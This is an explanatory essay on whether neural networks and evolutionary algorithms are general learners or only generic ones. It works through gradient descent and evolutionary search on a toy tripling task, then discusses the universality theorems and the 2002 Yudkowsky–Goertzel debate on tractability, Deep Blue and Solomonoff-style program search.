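# Are neural networks and evolutionary computation general learners, or only generic ones?

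## How the two methods work and why they apply to any problem

Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms are computer methods that reach solutions by repeated correction, without instructions written for the specific problem. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidate solutions and breeds new candidates from the better ones. Both methods are generic because people can apply them to almost any problem whose answers can be scored, whether or not they solve it with a reasonable amount of resources. A general learner must also make a wide range of problems easier to solve in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew this distinction in an April 2002 argument with fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the SL4 mailing list, and held that the two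 methods are only generic.

### A neural network learns to triple

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and passes the total through a fixed function. Yao, in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, writes this as

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, θ the threshold and f usually a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Units that stand between the input and the output are hidden units. In a feedforward network signals run one way only. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's output can come back to it at a later step.

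Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and a way to lower it. The usual way is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has two units in a row, with one weight each, a and b. If we leave out the thresholds and the curve to keep the arithmetic short, its output for an input x is b × a × x. The task is to triple a number, the only example is "1 in, 3 out", and the weights start at a = 1 and b = 2.

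1. Run the network forward. The first unit gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 = 2.
2. Compute the loss, here the squared error: (2 − 3)² = 1.
3. Work backwards for the slopes. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The output is b times the first unit's value, which is 1, so the slope for b is −2 × 1 = −2. The slope for the first unit's value is −2 × b = −4, and since that value is a × 1, the slope for a is also −4.
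4. Move each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, b becomes 2.1 and a becomes 1.2.
5. Repeat. The output is now 2.52 and the loss 0.23. One more round brings them to 2.81 and 0.04.

Step 3 is backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied from the output back to the input. One backward pass computes the slope for every weight in the network and takes only a small multiple of the forward run's computation, however many weights there are.

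Once a × b is close to 3, the network also triples 7, although no example contained a 7, because a chain like this can only multiply its input by a constant. A more flexible network could output 3 for an input of 1 and anything for any other input.

### An evolutionary algorithm on the same task

An evolutionary algorithm can tune the same two weights without computing a slope. Each candidate is a pair (a, b), and the loop follows the general scheme in Yao's survey.

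1. Draw a population at random, say (1, 2), (2.5, 1.6), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2).
2. Score every candidate. The outputs are 2, 4, 0.5 and −2, and the squared errors 1, 1, 6.25 and 25. A candidate's fitness is higher the lower its error.
3. Select parents by fitness: here, the first two pairs.
4. Apply crossover, which builds a child from parts of two parents. Swapping the second weights gives (1, 1.6) and (2.5, 2).
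5. Apply mutation, a small random change to each weight. Suppose the draws turn the children into (1.6, 1.8) and (2.3, 1.6). Their outputs are 2.88 and 3.68, and their errors 0.01 and 0.46.
6. Keep the best four of the parents and children as the next generation, and go back to step 2.

The first mutation was lucky. If it had lowered a by 0.6 instead of raising it, the child would have had an error above 5 and would have been discarded once better candidates filled the population. Nothing in the algorithm indicates beforehand which direction will help, so it has to test candidates to find out.

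In this round, crossover made both children worse than their parents, and mutation then repaired them. Crossover can produce bad children even when both parents are perfect. The pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both triple the input, but crossing them yields (1, 1) and (3, 3), which multiply it by 1 and by 9. Yao describes the same problem in larger networks. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but combining them usually produces a poor network, so many researchers evolved weights mainly by mutation.

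### Slopes against scores

Backpropagation works only if small changes in the weights produce small, computable changes in the loss. Evolution needs only a score for each candidate. According to Yao, the fitness function does not have to be differentiable or even continuous, so the score can be as simple as whether a game was won or a bridge stood up. However, evolution gets less information from each trial. Running a network with a million weights once gives an evolutionary algorithm a single number, whereas backpropagation gets a slope for every weight.

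Neither method has knowledge of the problem built in. A neural network's slopes are calculated from its own arithmetic, and only the examples and the loss carry information about the problem. Both methods improve candidate solutions using only scores or errors, so they are black-box methods in a broad sense.

Both methods search a fitness landscape, which consists of all the candidate solutions, their scores, and the steps that lead from one to another. For the tripling network, the landscape is a surface over the plane of a and b, with its lowest error along the curve a × b = 3. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, but at a = b = 0 it does not move, because both slopes are zero there even though the error is 9. A random mutation leaves that point at once. On rougher surfaces, a search may stop at a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but worse than the best.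 The steps matter as much as the scores because they determine which solutions are neighbours. Two good solutions may be separated by many bad ones if mutation flips one bit at a time, but they may be neighbours if it can flip several together.

Yao considered evolution less prone to local optima than backpropagation, and cited experiments in which evolutionary training was much faster. He also reported that it can be slow compared with improved versions of gradient training, and concluded that the best training algorithm depends on the problem. The evidence came from networks far smaller than today's, so the speed comparison is out of date. His conclusion is more interesting because it came from a specialist sympathetic to evolution.

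### What the universality theorems guarantee

The reputation of both methods as universal rests on theorems, and the theorems are exact.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied feedforward networks with a single layer of hidden units. Take any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε above zero. Then there is a finite sum

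G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

that stays within ε of f at every point. Here σ is any continuous sigmoid, and each term is one hidden unit, with incoming weights y, a threshold θ and an outgoing weight α. The result holds on condition that nobody limits the number of units or the size of the weights.

Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If sums of sigmoid units could not come close to every continuous function, then by a standard theorem of functional analysis there would be a nonzero signed measure (which assigns positive and negative values to regions of the input space) against which every sigmoid unit integrates to zero. A sigmoid made steep enough is practically a step, so that measure would have to vanish on every half-space, and only the zero measure does. Suitable network weights must therefore exist, but the proof does not show how to find them. Other mathematicians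 had constructive proofs, but these start from the function itself, which a learner does not have.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a broader result by a different method. Their activation function can be any "squashing" function that rises from 0 to 1, with or without jumps, and their networks can approximate every measurable function, which includes practically any function an engineer would meet. The guarantee is weaker for functions that are not continuous, because the network may be far off on a set of inputs with a small total probability. Hornik (1991) then showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function is enough to approximate continuous functions. He writes in the abstract that such mappings "can be learned", but the theorem proves only that networks can approximate them.

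Hornik, Stinchcombe and White concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. This is correct, and it rules out the suspicion that networks cannot represent most functions. But it is easy to read too much into the conclusion, because the theorem puts no bound on how much learning or how many hidden units a problem needs, and both can require a lot of computation.

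Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also proved that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Their network stores a stack of bits in one unit's activation as a base-4 fraction, q, in which the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1, which here gives 1. To remove that bit, it computes 4q − 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for a stack that holds a single 0.

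This construction gives only limited support to the claim that networks are general learners, for two reasons. First, the memory is unbounded only because the fraction can have unboundedly many digits; a number stored in 64 bits would hold at most 32 entries. Second, Siegelmann and Sontag worked out the weights from the Turing machine's rules instead of training the network, so whoever builds it must already have the program.

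The guarantee for evolutionary algorithms is about the search itself. In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph proved that the textbook genetic algorithm, which evolves strings of bits, never settles on the best solution. Mutation can turn any string into any other, so the algorithm is certain to keep finding the optimum and losing it again. But if the program keeps a copy of the best string found so far, the probability that this copy is the optimum tends to one. Rudolph's later survey, *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*, extended this result to almost any evolutionary algorithm that searches a finite set of candidates and whose mutations can reach all of them. His *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gave conditions for arbitrary sets.

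He called the result "not of practical interest" because a program that simply lists all the candidates in a finite set will also eventually find the best one. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) restates the result and proves it by treating evolution in the limit as exhaustive search. It adds that no finite number of generations is guaranteed to find the best candidate.

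The theorem is weak because it requires only that mutation have a nonzero chance of producing the right answer. Suppose mutation flips each bit of a 100-bit string with probability 1/100. If every bit is wrong, the chance of reaching the right string in one step is (1/100)¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰. Selection can shorten the wait enormously when partly correct strings score better than wrong ones, and this has been proved for particular classes of problem. Without such an assumption, little can be guaranteed about the wait. Rudolph recounts that Aytug and Koehler derived a bound on the number of generations without taking into account the function to be maximised. The settings that gave the best bound reduced the algorithm to pure random search, and the bound grew exponentially.

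### Feasible data and feasible time

None of these results guarantees a solution from a practical amount of data. The approximation theorems concern how closely a network can match a function across all its inputs, but a learner sees only examples. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n examples exactly, whatever the correct answers are. This is memorisation, and it does not determine the right answer for a new input. Siegelmann and Sontag mention that with a specially constructed sigmoid, a network of two nodes can fit any set of examples, which makes generalisation from examples impossible. Good predictions depend on inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The tripling network had a very strong bias that happened to suit the task. Hornik and colleagues do cite work by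 White showing that a network's estimate approaches the true function as examples accumulate, if the number of hidden units grows at the right rate, but this too is a result about the limit of infinitely many examples.

Time raises the same difficulty. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. It runs in exponential time if each increase of one in n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two running times differ greatly even when n is fairly small.

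| Size n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 billion | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 216,000 | 0.2 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps in the right-hand columns. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle problems ten times as large in the same time if running time grows as n³, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, n can increase by only about ten.

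Rudolph used this line to define an efficient evolutionary algorithm. Its expected running time must be polynomial in the size of the problem, and its chance of success must be at least one over a polynomial. Repeated runs can then make failure as unlikely as one wishes while keeping the total time polynomial. He also noted that finding the best-scoring string of bits is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems for which no such method is known. Evolutionary algorithms share this limit with every other known method.

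A neural network's size can explode in the same way. A crude way to approximate a function is to divide each input's range into ten parts and give each resulting cell its own units. Two inputs make 100 cells, and 100 inputs make 10¹⁰⁰. Functions with a helpful structure need far fewer units, but Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He had no proof, and the functions people want to learn may have little in common with most mathematical functions.

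Universal networks can differ in how much computation they need, as the history of the Turing machine result shows. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) describes a universal network of just under 100,000 units whose encoding slowed the simulation down exponentially. The 1992 version takes time proportional to the Turing machine's own, and a later one by Siegelmann and Sontag needs 886 units and runs in real time. All three networks compute the same things, but the later versions improved tractability, which is how little computation a system needs to reach a useful solution.

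Polynomial running time is only a rough guide to whether a method is practical. A running time of n²⁰ is impractical even at modest sizes, while an exponential running time can be manageable when n is small. Many users would also be happy with a good solution well short of the optimum, and the convergence theorems do not cover such solutions.

### Training method and trained model

The phrase "neural network" can refer to the training method, which is the procedure that adjusts a network (such as the five steps above), or to the trained model that results. The two can differ completely in how general they are. The same five steps would train the two-unit chain to halve numbers or multiply them by 40, while the model with a × b = 3 only triples them. Evolutionary search also divides into the algorithm and the candidate it ends up with, but that candidate can itself be a training method for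 networks, as in the work Yao describes on evolving learning rules.

The theorems of Cybenko, Hornik, and Siegelmann and Sontag concern which models exist, while Rudolph's convergence results concern what a method will eventually reach. None of them shows that a method can find a suitable model with bounded data and computation, and that would have to be shown before calling the method a general learner. If a single trained network handles a thousand tasks, that is good evidence of the network's ability, but it is evidence about the method only if we also consider the data and computation used to train it.

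## Yudkowsky's case that they are only generic

In April 2002 Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was finishing a long paper on how to build a general AI. The dispute began when Goertzel, an editor of the book that was to include the paper, commented on the draft. As they discussed the draft on the SL4 list, they found that they disagreed about whether evolution and neural networks have any general intelligence.

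In his 14 April post *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described evolution, neural networks and search trees (programs that look ahead through branching sequences of moves) as generic processes. He thought that they usually solve a tiny fraction of special cases, which AI projects mistake for the whole problem. Evolution, in his view, makes up for this with "an unreasonable amount of computational power".

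Goertzel agreed that such methods used too much computing power, but he thought they still had a kind of general intelligence. He and Yudkowsky largely agreed about how the methods behave. They disagreed over whether the definition of generality should take computing power into account, and Yudkowsky spends most of his argument trying to show that it should.

### A pattern has to be worth its cost

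Yudkowsky started with the word "pattern", because Goertzel's account of intelligence was based on it. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, defined a pattern as "a representation as something simpler". Yudkowsky revised both halves of this definition, so that Y is a pattern in X if Y produces a useful approximation of X and takes less computation than X does.

He illustrated the part about computation with a seed AI, a program meant to improve its own code, which has to decide whether each addition is worthwhile. Suppose it gains a small checker that looks for certain conditions in whatever the program is considering and brings up a relevant concept when it finds them. The checker has to run every time, even if the conditions seldom hold. If they hold once in 10,000 runs, each useful hit takes 10,000 runs, and the checker is worth having only if every other route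 to the concept, including blind search, would take more computation. Even a short, elegant checker can easily fail this test.

Yudkowsky compared programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers. Two such programs may work quite differently and share hardly a line of code, yet one can usefully stand in for the other. A copy with a single instruction blanked out looks almost identical to the original but is worthless. Surface similarity is therefore a poor guide, and Yudkowsky saw no way to define a better kind of similarity in the abstract. He instead assumed that the patterns are inside an AI that is trying to predict or change something, so the AI's failure would reveal a useless approximation.

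This makes the definition more practical but also harder to apply, because it can rank two patterns only inside a particular system with a particular goal, whereas Goertzel's version could in principle rank them by themselves. Yudkowsky also slightly overstated his contrast with Goertzel. He took "simpler" to mean a shorter program, but Goertzel's *The Evolving Mind* (1993) already had a separate term for how hard a process is to apply.

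### Distance and the tractability test

In *Re: definitions of pattern*, sent the next day, Yudkowsky (2002) described tractability in terms of a fitness landscape. The distance from a point P to a point Q is the amount of computing power a system S needs to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky also gave a narrower version, in which the distance is inversely proportional to the probability that S will take the step from P to Q. If that probability is one in 1,000, S needs about 1,000 tries, so a less probable step takes proportionally more computation. A bias that raises the probability to one in ten reduces this to about ten tries, so a bias in the right direction is as useful as a faster machine.

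Distance in this sense depends on the search method. In the tripling network, gradient descent cannot leave the point where both weights are zero, so for gradient descent every solution is infinitely far away. A method that mutates weights at random can reach the same solutions from that point in a modest number of tries. Yudkowsky stated explicitly that the distance is relative to the system and its knowledge base K, which is whatever the system already has when it starts on the problem.

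This definition also separates tractability from simplicity. For example, given the product of two 300-digit primes, the smaller prime is very simple in the sense of program length, because a few lines of code that try every possible divisor would eventually print it. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such cases exist, though he gave no example, and he still called simplicity "a special case of tractability". That is too strong, because if something can be simple but intractable, simplicity is at best an often reliable clue to tractability.

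Anything that shortens the distance between P and Q when S acquires it is useful. It contributes to *general* intelligence if it does this for a very broad range of Ps and Qs. Strength and breadth are separate requirements. A table of every sum of two 32-bit numbers would need about 18 billion billion entries, and a circuit that adds bit by bit can replace the whole table. As a knowledge base, the circuit is strong but narrow, because it makes every sum trivial and leaves every other problem as hard as before. Yudkowsky thought neural networks and evolutionary computation were broad but weak.

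Yudkowsky wrote that either method would count as general only if taking it as a knowledge base made a wide range of problems much more tractable, and did "not just render a wide range of problems theoretically solvable given unlimited computing power". The universality theorems therefore do not help a method pass this test, because Cybenko's result allows any number of hidden units and Rudolph's allows any number of generations.

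The rest of the argument is a single factual claim: the two methods "may apply to any problem, but they don't make the problem much more tractable". The posts contain no measurement to support it. The book chapter has a more careful version. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, whose draft he put online a week after the first post, wrote that people can train these methods on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". A shallow gradient here means a climb without any step too big for the search to find. (It does not mean a slope near zero, which would stall gradient descent.)

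Yudkowsky concedes more in the chapter than in the posts. He accepts that the methods succeed on a whole class of problems, and that this class grows as computers get faster. Faster computers would not make the methods more general by his definition, because getting from start to solution would still take the same amount of computation. But his claim that the methods "don't make the problem much more tractable" now has an exception for every problem with a gentle enough climb, and the size of that exception depends on how common such problems are.

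### When difficulties multiply and when they add up

The best part of the two posts is Yudkowsky's account of what makes a climb gentle. He attributed it to manageability, the degree to which solving the easy parts of a problem makes the hard parts easier.

Suppose a lock has two dials, each with 1,000 positions, and someone sets both at random on every try. If the lock gives no sign until both dials are right, opening it takes about 1,000,000 tries. If the first dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the person needs about 1,000 tries to hear the click, then leaves that dial alone and needs about 1,000 more for the second, or about 2,000 in all. Yudkowsky described this as a journey from P through Q to R. The lengths of the two legs multiply if Q has no visible value of its own, and they add up if Q is recognisably closer to the goal.

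The gap widens quickly with more dials. Ten silent dials would take about 10³⁰ tries, or some 30 trillion years at a billion tries a second. If each dial clicked when set correctly, 10,000 tries would be enough.

The difficulties add rather than multiply only if the searcher can keep the first step while looking for the second, and only if the click indicates that the step is correct. Some locks have false notches that feel right to a burglar but don't help open the lock, much like local optima in a search.

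The same arithmetic applies to biological evolution. Yudkowsky imagines five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each carried by 20% of a population. The chance that an animal inherits all five is one in 3,125. Evolution cannot build such a system all at once, and it does not spread a part because it will be useful later, so each addition has to be an advantage when it arrives. A human designer can plan several parts together and accept intermediate stages that do nothing. Yudkowsky saw this as a central difference between intelligence and evolution.

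Yet the example of the lock also counts against his verdict. An evolutionary algorithm keeps candidates with better scores, so if the score rises when the first dial is right, the algorithm keeps that setting while it works on the second. Blind search draws both dials afresh each time, so the click doesn't help it. On the lock with the click, evolution needs roughly 2,000 tries and blind search needs 1,000,000. This 500-fold reduction comes from the method, as his definition requires. On the silent lock, evolution has no advantage. His claim that these methods make problems little easier therefore depends on how many problems are like the silent lock, which he did not count.

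In Yudkowsky's account, expertise can make a problem manageable. A practised safecracker feels a resistance in the dial that a beginner misses, so only the safecracker finds the lock manageable. Expertise can shorten a step directly, or it can help the system recognize a good partial solution and so break the problem into more and smaller steps. Yudkowsky then asked whether expertise itself could build up in the same way, with simple skills making harder ones easier to acquire. He thought AI projects tended to fail because they wrote code for the immediate problem and ignored the levels above it: how manageable the problem is, how manageable the relevant expertise is, and how a system could come to improve its own design.

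One of Yudkowsky's own applications of the idea turned out badly. In *Re: DGI Paper*, written the day before the first of the two main posts, Yudkowsky (2002) rejected the internet as an environment for a young AI because it offered no way to build complex concepts out of simple ones. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and argued that none of the useful regularities were simple enough for the AI to reach. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: DGI Paper*, thought this "quite wrong". He had in mind financial and biological databases rather than web pages, and considered their landscapes quite tractable.

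Neither man had a measurement to support his view. Networks trained to predict web text have since learned a great deal from strings of symbols alone, so text evidently has intermediate steps that Yudkowsky did not see. This is consistent with the definition, which would classify text as more manageable than he supposed. But it suggests that a knowledgeable person can look at a problem and wrongly judge that it has no such steps.

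### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's main example was the pair of chess matches between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, reports that Kasparov won 4–2 in 1996 and lost 3½–2½ in 1997. Yudkowsky treated the two as about equal in skill and asked which had the stronger patterns. If strength is defined by simplicity, Deep Blue does, because its procedure is far simpler than whatever went on in Kasparov's head. But Yudkowsky gave the search rates as 1.8 moves a second for Kasparov and 2 billion for Deep Blue. If the results were equal, Kasparov's knowledge must have replaced an enormous amount of search, so his patterns are much stronger on a definition based on tractability.

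The figure of 2 billion is ten times too high, since IBM puts the speed at 200 million positions a second. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a commentary on the match, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan also gives 200 million. The computer scientists Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, in the same paper, give about 18 billion positions in three minutes, or 100 million a second. The error hardly matters to the argument, because anyone who accepts the reasoning when Deep Blue's speed advantage is about 1.1 billion to one would still accept it at the corrected ratio of about 110 million to one.

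A more serious problem is that Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as search. IBM doubled its speed between the two matches, but Simon and Munakata pointed out that this would let it look only a fraction of a move further ahead. If each position leads to four or five others worth examining, looking one more move ahead takes four or five times the work. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched saw a marked change in how the machine played. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge: a large store of openings, better valuations of positions, and an ability to weigh the pieces differently in different kinds of position. Their evidence was indirect, coming from the quality of the play and from statements by two people on the Deep Blue team. But IBM's own account also mentions a stronger evaluation function, better endgame databases and additional grandmasters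 as advisers.

Simon and Munakata's conclusion partly favours Yudkowsky. They thought that speed alone cannot solve complex problems, and that good human players almost certainly examine no more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move. However, if much of Deep Blue's strength was knowledge that people had put in by hand, the match was between two bodies of chess knowledge, one of them with a very fast search attached, and we can learn little from it about how a generic method does by itself. Deep Blue was also not a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm, so the example is relevant to those methods only because Yudkowsky had placed search trees in the same class.

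The comparison also switches units, because Yudkowsky defined distance as computing power and then counted positions. One position may take Kasparov far more computation than it takes Deep Blue. Yudkowsky writes in his chapter that the brain has a hundred trillion synapses and neurons that fire up to 200 times a second, which allows at most 2 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. IBM rates Deep Blue at 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. Even at a thousandth of its maximum, Kasparov's brain would have more than a thousand times as many synaptic events a second as Deep Blue has floating-point operations.

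That ratio is unreliable because a synaptic event is not a floating-point operation, most of the brain was not playing chess, and the figure for Deep Blue leaves out much of the work done by its custom chips. Still, by this count it is no longer clear that Kasparov used less computation to find his moves. Yudkowsky partly recognized the difficulty, and doubted whether a rate of positions per second applied to Kasparov at all. The count also omits the years Kasparov spent learning his patterns, which is harder to ignore now that later chess programs have learned theirs by playing against themselves.

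Only the general point still holds, which is that a player with good patterns needs to examine fewer possibilities. This is a sound reason to care about tractability as well as simplicity, but it is no basis for estimating how much a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm can contribute.

### Weak methods and nonspecific techniques

The suspicion that widely applicable methods lack power was an old one. In 1969 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, described what he called weak methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, or moving step by step towards a better score. These methods need little information about a problem, so they fit many problems but offer little power on any of them. A method that needs more information can achieve more, but on fewer problems.

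Both methods fit the description. An evolutionary algorithm generates, tests and climbs with a whole population at once. Gradient descent is also a form of hill climbing, but it requires a smooth loss and gets more information from each run. By Newell's standard, it is therefore less general but stronger than an evolutionary algorithm. Yudkowsky obscures this difference by classing both as generic processes.

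Newell used "general" to mean roughly what Yudkowsky meant by "generic", so they differ partly in terminology. The rest of the contrast is about whether a system can have both breadth and power. If single methods trade one for the other, no single method will be general in Yudkowsky's sense, and he accepted this. He thought a knowledge base would usually have to combine many processes before it contributed much to general intelligence. In the chapter he accused AI of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as Newton's laws explain motion. He also thought neural networks and evolutionary algorithms were popular partly because a programmer could use them without first building anything else.

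The roboticist Hans Moravec had come closer to Yudkowsky's wording eight years earlier. His *Thinking Nets* (1994) reviewed the book *Brainmakers*, in which the journalist David Freedman argued that neural networks would succeed where expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) had reached a dead end. Moravec called both approaches "nonspecific programming techniques", often inferior to methods designed for the problem at hand. He thought it highly improbable that anyone would build a fully intelligent machine with either alone, though both might have a place in one.

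His evidence was that commercial programs for speech recognition, translation, symbolic mathematics and industrial vision mixed numerical, statistical and logical methods, and that few of them were expert systems or neural networks. In a second review, in *The Brain Makers*, Moravec wrote that networks suited tasks with plenty of data, such as detecting credit card fraud or classifying sensor readings, but not long chains of inference.

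Moravec's remark is easier to test than Yudkowsky's because it compares a neural network with the best method people have designed for the same task. The result of that comparison can change over time, and it did. Neural networks later became the dominant method in speech recognition and translation, two of the fields Moravec had cited against them.

### What the test does not specify

The day before the first of the two posts, Goertzel complained that Yudkowsky used words in slightly unusual ways without defining them explicitly enough. He meant "perception" and "concept", but the complaint also applies to the tractability test.

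Yudkowsky never said which problems the "wide range" covers. If it covers every mathematically possible problem, arguably no learner could pass. If it covers the problems people want to solve, the verdict depends on which problems are included and how much each counts. A method that is excellent at Moravec's fraud detection but hopeless at his chains of inference could then either pass or fail.

Yudkowsky also did not fix a unit, as the chess example shows, or say how large a saving makes a problem "much" more tractable. He counts computing power, probabilities and chess positions at different points in the two posts. These measures may rise and fall together for a single system on a single problem, but they can give opposite rankings when we compare a brain with a machine, or a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm.

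The missing baseline matters most, because a problem becomes more tractable only in comparison with some other way of solving it. In the lock example, with a click on the first dial, an evolutionary algorithm needs about 2,000 tries. Blind search needs 1,000,000, so the algorithm is superb by comparison. But it looks mediocre beside a methodical person who hears the click and never tries the same position twice, since that person needs about 1,000 tries. Someone who already has the combination needs one. Yudkowsky mentioned blind search as one alternative when he discussed the checker, but he was plainly using human intelligence as his standard when he judged evolution inadequate. Both methods beat blind search on any problem where partial progress can guide the search, but in 2002 they failed at most things people could do.

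Yudkowsky did once compare the generality of neural networks and evolutionary computation with that of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb as it worked. He thought EURISKO "probably had generality equaling or exceeding" theirs. He gave no list of problems or running times, and he noted that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. EURISKO's source code was closed, so others could not check the comparison.

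The phrase "taking NN or EC as a knowledge base" also has two readings. It may refer to the method, meaning the code that adjusts weights or breeds candidates, or to everything the method has learned before it is applied to a new problem. Yudkowsky's remark that programmers can implement these tools without any "store of preexisting complexity" suggests the first. But his definition of general intelligence includes knowledge as well as system design, and he expected hard problems to become manageable through accumulated expertise. His verdict is plausible if he meant the method, because the code for an evolutionary algorithm fits on a page and contains nothing about chess, proteins or grammar. If he meant what the method has learned, he was predicting what such methods could ever learn, and evidence from the small networks of 2002 was not enough to settle that.

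## Goertzel's case that they are general but wasteful

Goertzel held that any black-box global optimisation algorithm (one that looks for the best solution anywhere in the landscape) has "a kind of 'general intelligence'". He added, "The problem is that it uses too many resources." Yudkowsky quotes both remarks in his reply of 14 April, which is the source used here.

Goertzel listed evolution and "some" methods based on neural networks and search trees. The "some" matters because plain gradient descent is a local method that follows the slope from wherever it starts. He also thought evolution gets much less general intelligence than a human brain does out of the same space and time. He thus distinguished the amount of general intelligence from the amount per unit of resources, whereas Yudkowsky included resource use in the definition of generality.

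### Patterns and complex goals

Goertzel's "representation as something simpler" has a mathematical form that is ten years older than the exchange. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, takes a program y that turns an input z into x. The pair (y, z) is a pattern in x if

a|y| + b|z| + cC(y, z) < |x|

where |y|, |z| and |x| are lengths, C(y, z) is the number of steps the program takes to run, and a, b and c are weights that the user chooses. In other words, producing x from y and z must cost less than writing x out.

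One of his examples is the 25-digit string 1000110001100011000110001. The instruction "replace every 1 with 10001" takes 11 symbols in his notation, and the input 11111 takes five more. The total of 16 is less than 25, so this is a pattern. If each of the five replacements also counts as one symbol, the total rises to 21, and the pattern is weaker but still there. If each counts as two, the total is 26 and there is no pattern. The weights determine how much computing time matters, and setting c to zero leaves it out.

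Goertzel (2002) defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments" in *intelligence*, a mailing-list message from that January. A goal or an environment is complex if it contains a rich variety of patterns. Other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if it can achieve more complex goals in more complex environments. In his March 2002 essay on the core concepts of AI, Goertzel conceded that any formal version of the definition would involve arbitrary decisions, and that nobody had yet used one to calculate or prove anything.

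The definition sets no time limit. By Rudolph's theorem, evolution can eventually achieve any goal that amounts to a search through finitely many candidates, but so can a program that simply lists them. Goertzel accepted a conclusion much like this, though many people would take it as a sign that the definition is missing something.

### A program that searches for programs

The March essay describes an AI that would be easy to write if computing power were practically unlimited. Its memory holds a current program, which controls what the system does, and a metaprogram, which chooses the current program.

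1. The metaprogram keeps a table of the system's history: what it perceived, what it did and how well it achieved its goals.
2. At every moment it goes through all programs shorter than some very large size N.
3. It rates each program on its size and on how well the system would have done by obeying it in the past.
4. The program with the best combination of brevity and success takes control until a better one turns up.

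Goertzel thought this would take a few hundred lines of code and could reach "arbitrarily great intelligence". He concluded that real AI is "basically a matter of memory and processing efficiency".

The metaprogram is extremely inefficient because it must go through all the candidate programs again at every moment. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of text. At a billion programs a second, one pass through them would take 80 trillion years.

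Step 3 also has a problem that more computing power does not solve. The table records the results of actions the system took, but a candidate program may recommend actions the system never tried. To rate such a program, the metaprogram needs a model of how the environment would have responded.

Goertzel took the idea from Solomonoff induction, a model of this kind that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s to predict the next item in a sequence. It uses every program that reproduces the sequence so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible continuation. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

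*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example of why length should matter. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which continues with 10. It also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. People choose 10 because the first rule is simpler. Solomonoff induction turns this preference, known as Occam's razor, into a calculation. No computer can do the calculation exactly, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will keep producing output or get stuck. Goertzel's metaprogram is a loose adaptation of Solomonoff induction, since it has a size limit, settles on a single program, and chooses actions as well as making predictions.

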